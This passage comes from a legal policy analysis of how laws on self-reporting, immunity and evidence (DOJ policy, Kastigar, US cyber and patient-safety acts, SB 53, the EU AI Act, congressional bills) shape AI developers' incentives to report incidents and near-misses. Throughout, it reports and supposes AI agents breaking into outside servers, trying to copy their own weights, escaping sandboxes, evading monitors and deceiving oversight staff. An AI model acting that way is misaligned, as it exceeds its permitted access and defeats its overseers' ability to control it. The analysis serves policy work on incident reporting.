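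Supporters of an audit privilege argued that companies would not examine themselves honestly if their findings could become evidence. EPA replied that an audit report may contain information that injured neighbors and investigators need, such as what caused a violation, how much harm it did and how to prevent another. EPA also threatened to take back authority over federal programs from states whose laws went too far. Federal courts had unanimously refused to recognize the privilege in government investigations. As an alternative, EPA promised not to use audit reports to start investigations, though it can still demand them if it has independent evidence of a violation.

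Guerrero and Innes compared the effects of these laws on state-level industries from 1989 to 2003. Privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, apparently by encouraging companies to audit themselves. More sweeping immunity increased pollution because it weakened companies' incentive to prevent it. States chose their own laws, so other differences between states may explain part of the result. Still, the study supports moderate forgiveness over either no forgiveness or sweeping immunity, and it counts against EPA's blanket opposition to privilege.

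### When the breach may be a crime

A developer whose agents break into someone else's computers may worry more about prosecutors than about regulators. In May 2025 the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised its policy on companies that report their own crimes. On March 10, 2026 the department extended a modified version to all corporate criminal cases except antitrust. That version replaced policies that separate offices had written since 2022, according to Venable's *DOJ Standardizes Its Corporate Criminal Enforcement Framework* (2026).

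The policy has three possible outcomes:

- **No prosecution.** The department declines to bring charges, and the company pays no penalty and gets no outside monitor. The company must disclose voluntarily, cooperate fully and fix the problem in good time, and there must be no aggravating circumstances. Davis Polk's *DOJ announces self-disclosure policy* lists pervasive or egregious misconduct and repeat offending as examples. Prosecutors may still decline to charge a company if such circumstances exist.
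- **A non-prosecution agreement.** This is for companies that come close to qualifying. Confusingly, the department calls these cases "near misses". Mondaq's *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* notes that they now earn a smaller discount on the fine than before.
- **The prosecutor's choice.** Companies that qualify for neither outcome depend on the prosecutor's discretion over the form of the settlement, its length and the fine.

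Suppose a developer discovers that its test agents have broken into a company's server and copied files. It tells the department within days, hands over the logs, makes its engineers available and repairs its sandbox. If there are no aggravating circumstances, the developer can expect to avoid charges.

Often, though, there may be no crime to prosecute. Most offences under the main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, require someone to have acted knowingly or intentionally. If no employee intended or knew about the break-in, prosecutors would struggle to prove a case, and a promise not to prosecute would be worth little. They would have a stronger case if engineers had noticed the break-in and let the agents continue. The developer would then need the promise more, but could be less sure of getting it, because prosecutors might call the conduct egregious.

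Repeated incidents could also make penalty relief harder to get. OpenAI notified dozens of third parties about its agents' actions, and a prosecutor could call misconduct on that scale pervasive. According to AGG's *DOJ Issues First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, the 2026 version of the policy also takes a broader view of repeat offending.

Timing could also cause disputes. JD Supra's *Department of Justice Releases Nationwide Corporate Enforcement Policy* says that the definition of a voluntary disclosure is narrow and that a company must act promptly and in good faith. Hugging Face announced the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. In a case like that, prosecutors would have to decide whether a developer can still disclose voluntarily when the attack is public but the attacker's identity is not. Some disclosures made elsewhere, such as to another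 agency, may now earn credit, according to Mondaq.

Even a company that qualifies gets protection only from federal criminal charges. State attorneys general can still investigate it, the FTC can bring a civil case, and the owner of the server can sue. Unlike the cartel policy, this one does not guarantee protection for individual employees, so the executive who has to approve a disclosure might be giving prosecutors evidence against himself.

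## Limits on using a report as evidence

Penalty relief reduces what a company pays, but prosecutors, regulators and plaintiffs can still use its report as evidence. Legislators who want to limit this have to restrict who may use the report and against whom.

### Immunity for witnesses

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give evidence that could convict them of a crime. Prosecutors can overcome a refusal by granting immunity, and the Supreme Court decided how much immunity they must grant in *Kastigar v. United States* (1972). The witnesses had use and derivative-use immunity but still refused to answer a federal grand jury in California, arguing that the Constitution entitled them to transactional immunity.

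The Court disagreed. It held that the privilege protects people from being convicted through their own compelled words, not from prosecution itself. Immunity that covers the testimony and everything derived from it therefore fully replaces the privilege. Prosecutors can still bring charges based on independent evidence, and the Court said the immunity statute "grants neither pardon nor amnesty".

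In 1892, the Supreme Court rejected a statute that kept a witness's testimony out of court but let prosecutors use it to find other evidence. Because this plain use immunity was not enough, Congress switched to transactional immunity the next year and mostly kept to it until 1970.

The witnesses in *Kastigar* also objected that nobody could trace all the subtle ways testimony might help a prosecutor. The Court responded by putting the burden of proof on the government. A defendant only has to show that he testified under immunity about matters related to the charges. Prosecutors must then prove that all their evidence came from a source "wholly independent" of the testimony.

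This burden can be hard to meet. Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, testified to Congress under immunity on live television in 1987. Prosecutors had sealed much of their evidence beforehand, but an appeals court set aside his convictions in 1990 because trial witnesses had heard his testimony and it might have influenced theirs.

AI reports could create a similar difficulty. Under the U.S. Code, CISA must make cyber incident reports available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. If an AI law combined sharing this fast with derivative-use immunity, a prosecutor might be unable to prove that no investigator or witness had learned anything from the report. The immunity would then be almost as broad as transactional immunity, even though the legislature had not intended that. Keeping a record of who has read each report would reduce the problem.

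### Why companies need a statute

Use immunity under *Kastigar* does little for a company that reports a near-miss. American companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination, and an executive's own privilege covers only compelled evidence, not information the executive volunteers. The immunity also applies only in criminal cases, so it does not protect against civil fines or private lawsuits.

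The U.S. Supreme Court's *Braswell v. United States* (1988) traces this rule to a 1906 decision, in which the Court reasoned that because the state creates corporations, it may inspect their books. Randy Braswell had to hand over the records of two small companies, though he was president of both and the only shareholder of one. But the Court barred prosecutors from telling a jury that he personally had produced the documents. A Justice Department (2019) brief quotes a trial court that applied the same rule to limited liability companies.

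The government must therefore grant an individual immunity in return for compelled testimony, but it can demand a company's records without granting immunity. Any protection for the company has to come from a legislature.

Immunity for employees doesn't protect their employer. Suppose an engineer who switched off a monitor refuses to testify, and prosecutors grant her immunity. They then can't use her testimony, or the logs it leads them to, against her, but they can use both against her employer.

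EU law gives companies slightly more protection against self-incrimination. The European Court of Justice (1989) ruled on the European Commission's demands for information from Orkem and Solvay, two chemical companies suspected of breaking competition law. It found that companies have no general right to refuse to give evidence against themselves. But the Commission may not force a company to give answers that might amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove it. According to *Orkem v Commission (Judgment)*, one of the improper requests was for details of "every step or concerted measure" that the companies had considered or adopted to support price increases. The Commission can still require factual answers and existing documents, even if they prove the infringement.

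Under the same approach, an AI regulator could demand a developer's logs and ask when its agent reached an outside server and which filter was active, but could not ask the developer to list the precautions it had unlawfully omitted. This limit gives the developer very little protection in a typical near-miss, because the logs and a few factual answers may prove everything. The court later held that national courts need not apply the *Orkem* rule in disputes between private parties, so the rule doesn't help against a victim's lawsuit either.

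### The cyber incident reporting act of 2022

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 provides for mandatory reports to CISA by companies in sectors such as energy and finance. Its main protections are in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*:

- No federal, state, local or tribal government may regulate or penalize the company using information that it obtained solely through the report.
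- Nobody may sue the company for submitting the report.
- Nobody may obtain the report through discovery or use it in a court or regulatory proceeding. The same applies to drafts and other records that the company created for the "sole purpose" of preparing it.
- The report is exempt from public records requests, and submitting it does not waive legal privilege or trade secret protection.

The first protection depends on the word "solely", so a regulator that learned of the event from a victim or a newspaper can act on that knowledge. It is less clear whether a regulator can read the report and then demand the logs. A company could argue that the demand uses the report, but the act has no equivalent of the *Kastigar* burden, so the company might have to prove how the regulator found out. The protection also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies meet its reporting rules by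 filing with CISA. An AI regulator trying to spare developers from filing twice could therefore remove their protection.

Prosecutors have more freedom than regulators, because the government may use a report to investigate and prosecute an offence arising out of the incident. Congress presumably had hackers in mind, with the reporting company as the victim. When a developer's own agent did the hacking, the company that reports it may also be the suspect. Prosecutors could not put the report before a jury, but they could use it to find other evidence, so in criminal cases the developer gets use immunity without derivative-use immunity.

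The bar on lawsuits covers only suits based solely on the act of submitting a report, so a victim can still sue over the incident itself.

Companies that stay silent can lose the protection. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to file a required report, it can ask for information, and the company's answer gets the same protection as a report. If CISA gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, it can issue a subpoena. Under the U.S. Code, it may then give what it learns from the subpoena to prosecutors or regulators for use against the company. A company that has missed its deadline therefore still has a reason to cooperate.

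Voluntary reports get the same protections as mandatory ones, which would suit AI developers that the mandatory rules don't cover. But the act's definition of a cyber incident excludes events that imminently, but not actually, jeopardize a computer system. If a filter stops an agent from copying its weights and the developer reports the event, the act might not protect the report.

### The 2015 act and its expiry dates

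The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators", such as the method an attacker used to defeat a security control, with the government and with each other. It bars lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving these indicators, and it includes an exemption from antitrust law, which matters when the companies are competitors. A developer could probably use the act to warn rivals about a technique that its agent had used to escape a sandbox. The act would be less useful for explaining how the developer's training methods had made the agent try to escape.

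The act does not generally bar plaintiffs from using shared information as evidence in a lawsuit over the underlying event. It does restrict regulators, but the U.S. Code provision on state and local governments mainly protects "lawful activity", so it might not protect a developer that broke a rule. Sharing is voluntary, and companies face no liability under the act for choosing not to take part.

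Congress gave the act a ten-year life and has extended it only for short periods since. The act lapsed on October 1, 2025. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) reports that Congress revived it on November 12, but only through January 30, 2026. It then lapsed again for a few days. On February 3, President Trump signed an extension to September 30. Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) notes that this extension was retroactive to the original expiry date. Another stopgap runs until December 11, 2026.

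MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that the House included an extension of the cyber information-sharing law through 2035 in its annual defense bill, with the support of 35 business associations. The Senate had not begun floor debate on its own version by early November. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul as the main obstacle to a long renewal, because he wants it to address free speech concerns. After the midterm elections, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defense bill's future uncertain. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that, as of November 23, the law was still due to expire on December 11.

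If the act expired, it would still protect information shared while it was in force, but new sharing would be at risk. During a lapse, a company's lawyers have to guess whether Congress will renew the act retroactively, and the cautious choice is to wait. Industry groups, which have an interest in renewal, also warned that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a new Treasury clearinghouse through which companies and agencies find and patch software vulnerabilities. Nobody has published a good measure of how much sharing fell during the earlier lapses, but a developer that discovers a near-miss during a lapse would have an obvious reason to delay warning others.

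### Hospitals, Germany and NIS2

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals stronger protection. They can send reports and analyses of medical errors to patient safety organizations, which study reports from many hospitals and give advice. Material that a hospital prepares for this purpose and submits becomes "patient safety work product". Plaintiffs cannot obtain it or use it in court, and licensing boards cannot use it to discipline the hospital. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses it in breach of the act can be fined.

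Medical records, bills and other original records are not protected, even when copies go to a patient safety organization. In a criminal case, a judge can release protected information after examining it privately and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, is material to the case and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organization normally has 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach of personal data. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act lets the authorities use that notice against the notifier in criminal or administrative-fine proceedings only if the notifier consents. The rule exists because it would be unfair for the state to force a company to report itself and then use the report to fine it. It doesn't stop people whose data leaked from using the notice in a claim for damages. German lawyers disagree about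 whether the authorities may follow up a notice to find other evidence, and about whether EU law permits the rule for companies at all.

The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022, which sets cybersecurity duties for important organizations, has the weakest wording. It provides that the "mere act of notification" must not expose the notifier to increased liability. A regulator therefore can't penalize a company for filing, but the clause doesn't prevent it from using what the company wrote. NIS2's one advantage for near-misses is that it defines them and expressly invites voluntary reports. Such a report must not lead to obligations that the company would otherwise have avoided, although criminal investigators remain free to act.

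| Law | Use by a regulator against the reporter | Use in a victim's lawsuit | Near-misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cyber reporting act, 2022 | Barred if the report is the only source, with exceptions | Report and drafts barred | Apparently excluded |
| US cyber information sharing act, 2015 | Limited, mainly for lawful activity | No general bar | Covered if the company shares a threat indicator |
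| US Patient Safety Act, 2005 | Protected material barred | Protected material barred | Covered |
| German data protection act | Notice usable only with consent | No bar | Not covered, because the duty concerns actual breaches |
| EU NIS2 directive, 2022 | Contents usable | Contents usable | Voluntary reports expressly invited |

A legislator who copied only one of these laws for AI would leave a large gap in protection. The two laws that keep reports out of victims' lawsuits come from the United States, where such lawsuits are more common and more expensive. The German rule would better protect a developer that mainly feared a regulator's fine.

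### Records made for another purpose

Even the strongest of these laws protects only particular documents, and the same facts usually appear in others that it does not cover. The leading American case on this point concerns a road intersection.

Congress pays states and counties to improve dangerous roads, but they must first survey their roads for hazards. Local governments feared that crash victims would use the surveys to sue them. In 1987 Congress barred the use of the surveys as evidence, in what is now section 409 of the federal highway law. Courts read the bar narrowly, and Congress extended it twice, to pretrial discovery in 1991 and to information that a government had merely "collected" for the program in 1995.

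In 1996 Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a crash at a junction in Pierce County, Washington. The county had already applied for federal money for the junction. When Guillen asked for the junction's accident history, the county refused because it had gathered the accident reports for its application. vLex's *Supreme Court Docket Report* (2002) recounts that a state appeals court ordered disclosure of the sheriff's copies, which his department had not collected for the funding program. The state's highest court then held part of section 409 unconstitutional.

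In *Pierce County, Washington v. Guillen* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the section but interpreted it in a way that protected plaintiffs. The road department's copy of an accident report was protected if the department had collected it for its funding application, but the sheriff's copy of the same report was not, because the sheriff had made it for law enforcement. The Court saw no sign that Congress had wanted to leave crash victims worse off than they would have been without the funding program.

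Legislators can test a protection for AI reports by checking whether it takes away evidence that a victim could have demanded before the reporting law existed. The agent's logs are evidence of this kind, so a protection passes if it leaves them available and fails if it covers them because the developer attached them to a report.

State courts have had more trouble applying the idea to hospitals. *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014) concerned an incident report written after a patient died following spinal surgery. The hospital had kept the report in its protected system, but Kentucky's Supreme Court refused to protect information that state rules already required hospitals to record. The court relaxed this rule in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse* (2016), allowing a hospital that has met its state reporting duties to keep its protected files closed. If the hospital has not met them, a judge may examine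 the files privately and release whatever the state reports should have contained.

Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017). Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents", and the court held that the federal act did not override it. Hospitals there had to disclose reports they had believed were confidential. But a federal appeals court later held in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024) that a hospital can protect a report even if it also uses the report for another purpose.

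These disputes matter because a hospital has to decide what to write down years before it knows which court will hear the case. AI developers could face the same uncertainty if a federal law protected their reports but states imposed their own reporting duties, as some state AI statutes already do. The Kentucky outcome suggests a way to reduce this uncertainty, since the hospital there could tell in advance what it had to do to keep its files protected.

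### One report in a lawsuit

Suppose a developer is testing an agent that finds a password online, enters a freight company's booking system and deletes a week of orders, costing the company $5 million. Two weeks earlier, one of the developer's engineers had warned her manager in a chat message that the test network could reach the internet. The developer tells the freight company what happened and voluntarily reports the incident to CISA under the 2022 act. The freight company sues for negligence. Assume the court applies the act to a company whose own agent caused the incident, although Congress wrote it mainly for victims of hacking.

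| Evidence | Can the freight company use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The report and its drafts | No | The developer created them solely to report |
| The agent's logs and reasoning traces | Yes | The test system recorded them anyway |
| The engineer's chat message | Yes | She wrote it before the incident |
| The engineer's testimony about what she saw and did | Yes | The act protects documents and communications, not memories |
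| An analysis that the developer used for both the report and the repair | Probably | Reporting was not its sole purpose |
| A regulator's later findings | It depends on the regulator's sources | The act does not clearly cover findings that draw on a report |

The engineer can testify that the network was open and that she told her manager, but the freight company's lawyer cannot ask for the text she drafted for CISA. This distinction is workable, but it depends on her remembering the events separately from the report, which may be difficult if she spent a week writing it.

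The analysis is the most contentious item. A developer's engineers would naturally write one document explaining what went wrong and use it both to repair the sandbox and to inform CISA. Under the sole-purpose test, that document loses its protection because it serves more than one purpose. Lawyers may respond by having the engineers write a candid analysis for internal use and a shorter report for the government, which then learns less. Or they may tell the engineers to put as little as possible in writing.

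A later investigation could expose the same facts. If the FTC obtained the logs by subpoena and concluded that the developer had ignored a warning, the freight company could try to use that conclusion as evidence, since federal evidence rules often admit the factual findings of official investigations. But if the FTC had only repeated the developer's report, admitting its findings would defeat the act's purpose. Under aviation law, crash victims suing for damages may not use the NTSB's final accident report, which states the probable cause, but they can use its investigators' factual reports.

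Federal courts do not normally let a plaintiff use a developer's later safety improvement to prove that the developer had been negligent. The plaintiff can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the developer denies it. As with protected reports, the concern is deterrence, since people might hesitate to fix a hazard if the fix could be used against them.

The freight company can therefore still win, but it has to do without a clear account of the incident in the developer's own words and pay experts to reconstruct what happened from the logs.

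### What the bar is worth to a developer

The freight company already knew about the incident. A potential plaintiff may learn of a near-miss only from the report, so keeping the report out of court helps the developer less.

Take the case from the first section in which the regulator waives its penalty but lawsuits would cost the developer $4 million, publicity another $1 million, and hiding the near-miss $4 million. Suppose the $4 million comes from a 50% chance that investors sue, a 50% chance that they win, and damages of $16 million. If a law bars the report as evidence, the investors can still get the logs, and their chance of winning falls only to 40%. The expected cost of lawsuits is then

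50% × 40% × $16 million = $3.2 million.

With publicity, reporting costs $4.2 million, so the developer still does better by hiding the near-miss. If the report is also confidential and the chance of a lawsuit falls to 25%, the expected cost of lawsuits drops to $1.6 million. Reporting then costs at most $2.6 million, so the developer reports.

In this example, confidentiality gives more protection than the bar on evidence because it affects whether anyone sues at all. The numbers are invented, but the same should be true whenever the logs prove most of the case. A bar on evidence gives more protection when the report contains something the logs do not, such as an admission that managers understood the risk.

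### What victims lose

Critics object that these laws help companies at the expense of those the companies harm. The protection hurts a hospital patient or freight company most when other evidence is missing, because that is when they may most need the report.

Defenders answer that without the protection the report would not exist, so the victim loses nothing. This is a good answer for voluntary reports, but a weaker one when the law requires a report, because the company would have had to write one anyway. Defenders can still say that protection makes reports more candid. A developer that expects a plaintiff to read its report can comply with the law by writing two vague paragraphs. The hospital experience doesn't settle how much more a protected developer would disclose. More than half of American general hospitals were working with a patient safety organization by 2019, according to the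 US health department's inspector general, so the protection did attract participants, but this doesn't show how candid their reports were.

Keeping a report confidential can harm victims more than barring its use as evidence, because people cannot demand logs about an event they have never heard of. The State Department and the Philadelphia police apparently did not know that an Anthropic model had contacted them until the company told them. If a developer could satisfy the law by reporting to a regulator in confidence, some victims would never learn that they had a claim.

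Companies may also move damaging facts into protected files. A manager could tell engineers to record safety concerns only in the reporting system, keeping them out of ordinary email and chat. Hospital plaintiffs make this complaint about incident reports, and the *BayCare* decision arguably makes the practice easier. The sole-purpose test in the 2022 act makes it harder, because an engineer who writes a warning to get a hazard fixed has another purpose. But the test also removes protection from the combined analyses that a regulator would most like to see, so a legislature has to decide which problem is more serious.

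The problem would be worse if the developer deleted its logs. If it reported an incident and then erased the logs on a routine 90-day schedule, the only remaining record would be a report that nobody could use in court.

### Protecting the analysis but not the facts

The most common solution is to divide the report into two parts. The first would state what the agent did, when, on whose systems and which controls were active, and victims and regulators could use it. The second would contain the developer's opinions about causes, its employees' criticisms and its ideas for improvement, and nobody could use it against the developer. EU cartel law similarly protects a company's leniency statement but not the emails that existed before it.

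For AI, the line between fact and analysis is sometimes unclear. "The agent sent 40 requests to an outside server" is a fact, while "The agent was trying to avoid the monitor" is an interpretation, even if almost the same words appear in the agent's reasoning trace. A statute could treat anything the system recorded automatically, including reasoning traces, as fact, and anything people wrote afterwards to explain the event as analysis. The protection would not cover an engineer's warning from before the event.

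This division gives the developer less protection than it might want. In the freight case, the logs and the chat message may be enough for the developer to lose the lawsuit. But the report no longer makes the developer's position much worse, so a developer whose victim already knows about the incident has little reason to withhold its explanation. The division would not persuade a developer to report a near-miss it expected to keep completely secret, because the factual part of the report would alert potential plaintiffs.

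For near-misses, a legislature could therefore keep both parts confidential, since by definition nobody has suffered the harm in question. Once an agent had reached someone else's system, the developer would have to tell the owner separately, and that notice would not be protected. Some events would be hard to classify, and a developer would be tempted to call an incident a near-miss. Making the protection conditional on a correct classification would discourage this, but honest developers would be less certain that their reports were protected.

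Several further clauses would address the leaks and abuses described above:

- Developers keep the relevant logs for a fixed period, and those that destroy them lose the protection.
- A regulator that brings a case after receiving a report must prove that its evidence came from elsewhere, as prosecutors must under *Kastigar*.
- An analysis keeps its protection if the developer also uses it to repair the hazard, provided that the underlying records stay available.
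- A judge can privately examine a protected analysis and release it if a seriously injured person cannot reasonably get the same information from another source.
- Reports filed while the law is in force stay protected if it later expires.

The exception for injured people is the hardest to get right. The Patient Safety Act has a similar exception, but only for crimes. Extending it to private lawsuits would mean a developer could never be sure its analysis would stay out of court. Limiting the exception to cases where the developer had lost or destroyed the original records would keep most of that certainty. A developer would face little risk if it preserved its logs, and would be responsible for the gap in the evidence if it didn't.

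## What AI reporting laws and bills protect

The cyber and hospital statutes protect reports of AI near-misses only incidentally, if at all. Legislators have since written laws specifically for AI incidents, but most of them require reports without limiting how the government may use them. One bill, which Congress has not passed, would bar regulators and plaintiffs from using a report against the developer that filed it.

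No federal law yet covers the reporting of AI near-misses. CNA reported in September 2026 that an American developer that discovers alarming behavior in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it, unless the event exposes data, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under an industry-specific rule. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but the disclosure is public and carries no legal protection.

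### California and the states that followed

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

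- Unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury
- Harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- A model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

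Only the last category can include a near-miss, because the others require actual harm. If an agent tries to copy its weights and a network filter blocks the transfer, the developer does not have to report the attempt unless the agent also deceived the developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

The reporting deadline is 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general enforces a penalty of up to $1 million for developers that break the law, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Lawmakers cut the maximum fine from $10 million in an earlier draft and dropped a requirement to report hacking that caused no physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*.

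The reporting section of California's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces in full, exempts the reports from the state's Public Records Act. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary with anonymized and aggregated information. But the office and the attorney general may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and need only "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security first.

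The law does not limit the use of a report against the developer that filed it. Large developers must also follow the safety plans they publish and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A report that explains which control failed could help the attorney general show that a developer had broken either rule.

New York's legislature originally chose a broader reporting duty. The version of its RAISE Act that San Francisco Public Press described in 2025 required reports even for events that had only the potential for serious harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The final version largely adopts California's definition of an incident but requires reports within 72 hours. It allows fines of up to $1 million for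 a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it gives developers no immunity for what they report.

Illinois has a related law, SB 315. In the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the sponsors of a federal bill that would override all three state laws describe them as closely related.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies that provide the most capable of these models must report "serious incidents" without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

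- Death or serious harm to someone's health
- Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- A breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- Serious harm to property or the environment

A near-miss leads to none of them, so the act does not require a report.

The act sets no deadline in days for these providers, but a voluntary code of practice signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google does. Signatories file a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and 15 days for most other serious harm. The code counts a model's removal of its own weights as a cybersecurity breach, but not a blocked attempt to remove them.

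The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power began on August 2, 2026, a year after the reporting duty. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports, but the act doesn't stop the Commission from using a report to fine the company that wrote it.

Article 99 of the act appears to offer some leniency for self-reporting to companies such as those that sell high-risk AI systems. When national authorities set a fine, they must consider how they learned of the infringement, and in particular whether the company notified them of it. The Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under Article 101, which does not mention self-notification. It refers to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, to proportionality, and to any commitments the provider has made,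 including under the code.

The Commission could still reduce a fine because a company confessed, since proportionality is a flexible idea, but frontier developers have no promise that it will. Even where Article 99 applies, it specifies no discount, unlike EPA's policy or the EU's own cartel rules. It also rewards a company for notifying an infringement, and a company can report an incident in detail without admitting that it broke any rule.

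### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose lead sponsors are Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, copies much of California's list but drops the requirement of injury, so developers would have to report loss of control and unauthorized access to model weights even when nobody was hurt. A developer would have 72 hours from when it learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. Each violation could cost it up to $1 million a day.

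The bill has no near-miss clause. Besides incident reports, it would require large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. A near-miss might appear in that summary, but the developer would decide how much to say about it.

Developers would file incident reports through a confidential channel, and only officials with a specific need to know could read them. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the reports, and those who did could sue a developer for breaking the bill's reporting rules. Nothing in the bill would limit how they or anyone else used a report against the developer. The bill's exemption from the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), the federal public-records law, covers only the work of licensed outside auditors, so officials who wanted to withhold an incident report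 would have to rely on FOIA's general exemptions, such as the one for trade secrets.

Those auditors would also get broad protection from lawsuits. If a model they assessed later caused a catastrophe, victims could sue them only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. The sponsors therefore saw a need for some immunity, but gave it to the companies that check developers and not to developers that report themselves.

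A report under this bill could also halt a project. The Commerce Secretary could suspend work for up to 45 days on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, then extend the suspension by renewable periods of 90 days. A government needs that power in an emergency, but it adds to the risk of delay that already discourages reporting.

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require reports of much more and protect them much better. A developer would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department if, for example, a model tried to evade oversight, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to a system. An attempt would be enough, so the blocked transfer of weights would be reportable. The bill exempts behavior that a developer deliberately provoked in a test, provided that the model is not in public use and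 the behavior does not suggest that it would act similarly in public use.

Moran's bill also has a narrow, explicit near-miss clause. It covers serious events that were reasonably likely to occur and that only luck prevented, such as a third party's intervention or a user's lack of skill. It does not apply if the developer's own safeguards prevented the event, so a developer whose filter stopped a user from getting help with a weapon would have nothing to report under it. This excludes the many routine cases in which safeguards work, but also some valuable ones, such as a danger that got past four safeguards before the fifth stopped it, which would reveal a lot about the first four.

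Silence could cost a developer up to $2 million a day. In return, its report would get several protections:

- Nobody could obtain the report through discovery or use it as evidence in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer. The same would apply to material created solely to prepare it.
- No federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.
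- The report would be exempt from federal, state and local public-records laws, and filing it would not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege.

The bill preserves liability that rests on "information obtained independently of the report". This comes close to derivative-use immunity, because evidence found through the report would not be independent of it. Unlike the 2022 cyber reporting act, the bill also covers criminal cases. When prosecutors charge an immunized witness, they must prove that their evidence was independent. The bill doesn't place that burden on the government, so courts would have to decide who carries it.

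Other gaps would remain. Officials could use a report to prevent a risk to national security or public safety, possibly by restricting the model. The bar on using a report as evidence protects only the developer, so prosecutors could use it against an engineer, an outside evaluator or a cloud company. Leaks would also be more likely because ten congressional leaders and committee chairs would learn of each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or ongoing and within 30 days otherwise.

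Neither bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House sent the bill to two committees when it was introduced on July 23, and it was still there in September. Moran's draft dates from June, and in September CNA listed such a bill among proposals introduced but not passed. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

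| | Status | Near-misses | Deadline | Maximum fine | Secrecy | Limit on use against the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Only some cases of deception by a model | 15 days | $1m per violation | Exempt from public-records requests | None |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Much as in California | 72 hours | $1m, then $3m | Modelled on California's | None |
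| EU AI Act and code | In force; fines since August 2026 | Not covered | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 3% of turnover or €15m | Officials must protect confidential information | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Only some cases of deception by a model | 72 hours | $1m a day | Restricted access; no express exemption for incident reports | None |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Bill | Attempts by a model; serious events that only luck prevented | 7 days | $2m a day | Exempt from public-records requests | Report barred, with exceptions |

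### Secrecy is not immunity

The last two columns of the table are easy to confuse. An exemption from public-records requests limits who can demand a copy of the information from the government, while immunity limits what people who have the information may do with it.

If a developer in California reports that its model deceived the staff monitoring it, the Office of Emergency Services can refuse to give the report to a journalist. The office can also send the report to the attorney general, who can use it to seek a penalty. An investor who sues the developer can demand the developer's own copy in discovery, and the exemption gives the developer no ground to refuse.

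Keeping a report secret reduces the risk of lawsuits, but only while it stays secret. Reports of serious events are the most likely to become known, so a developer is most likely to lose this protection when the report could harm it most.

Federal law could change the protections developers have when they report incidents in California. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties on developers. Developers would then lose California's clear exemption, report under a federal system that lacks one, and send reports to state attorneys general who had asked for them. Moran's bill could instead strengthen developers' protections without overriding any state law. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting law in place of the state's requirements if the federal standard is equivalent or stricter. If the office accepted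 Moran's bill, a developer could satisfy both governments with one federal report and keep the federal protections.

### The Hugging Face breach

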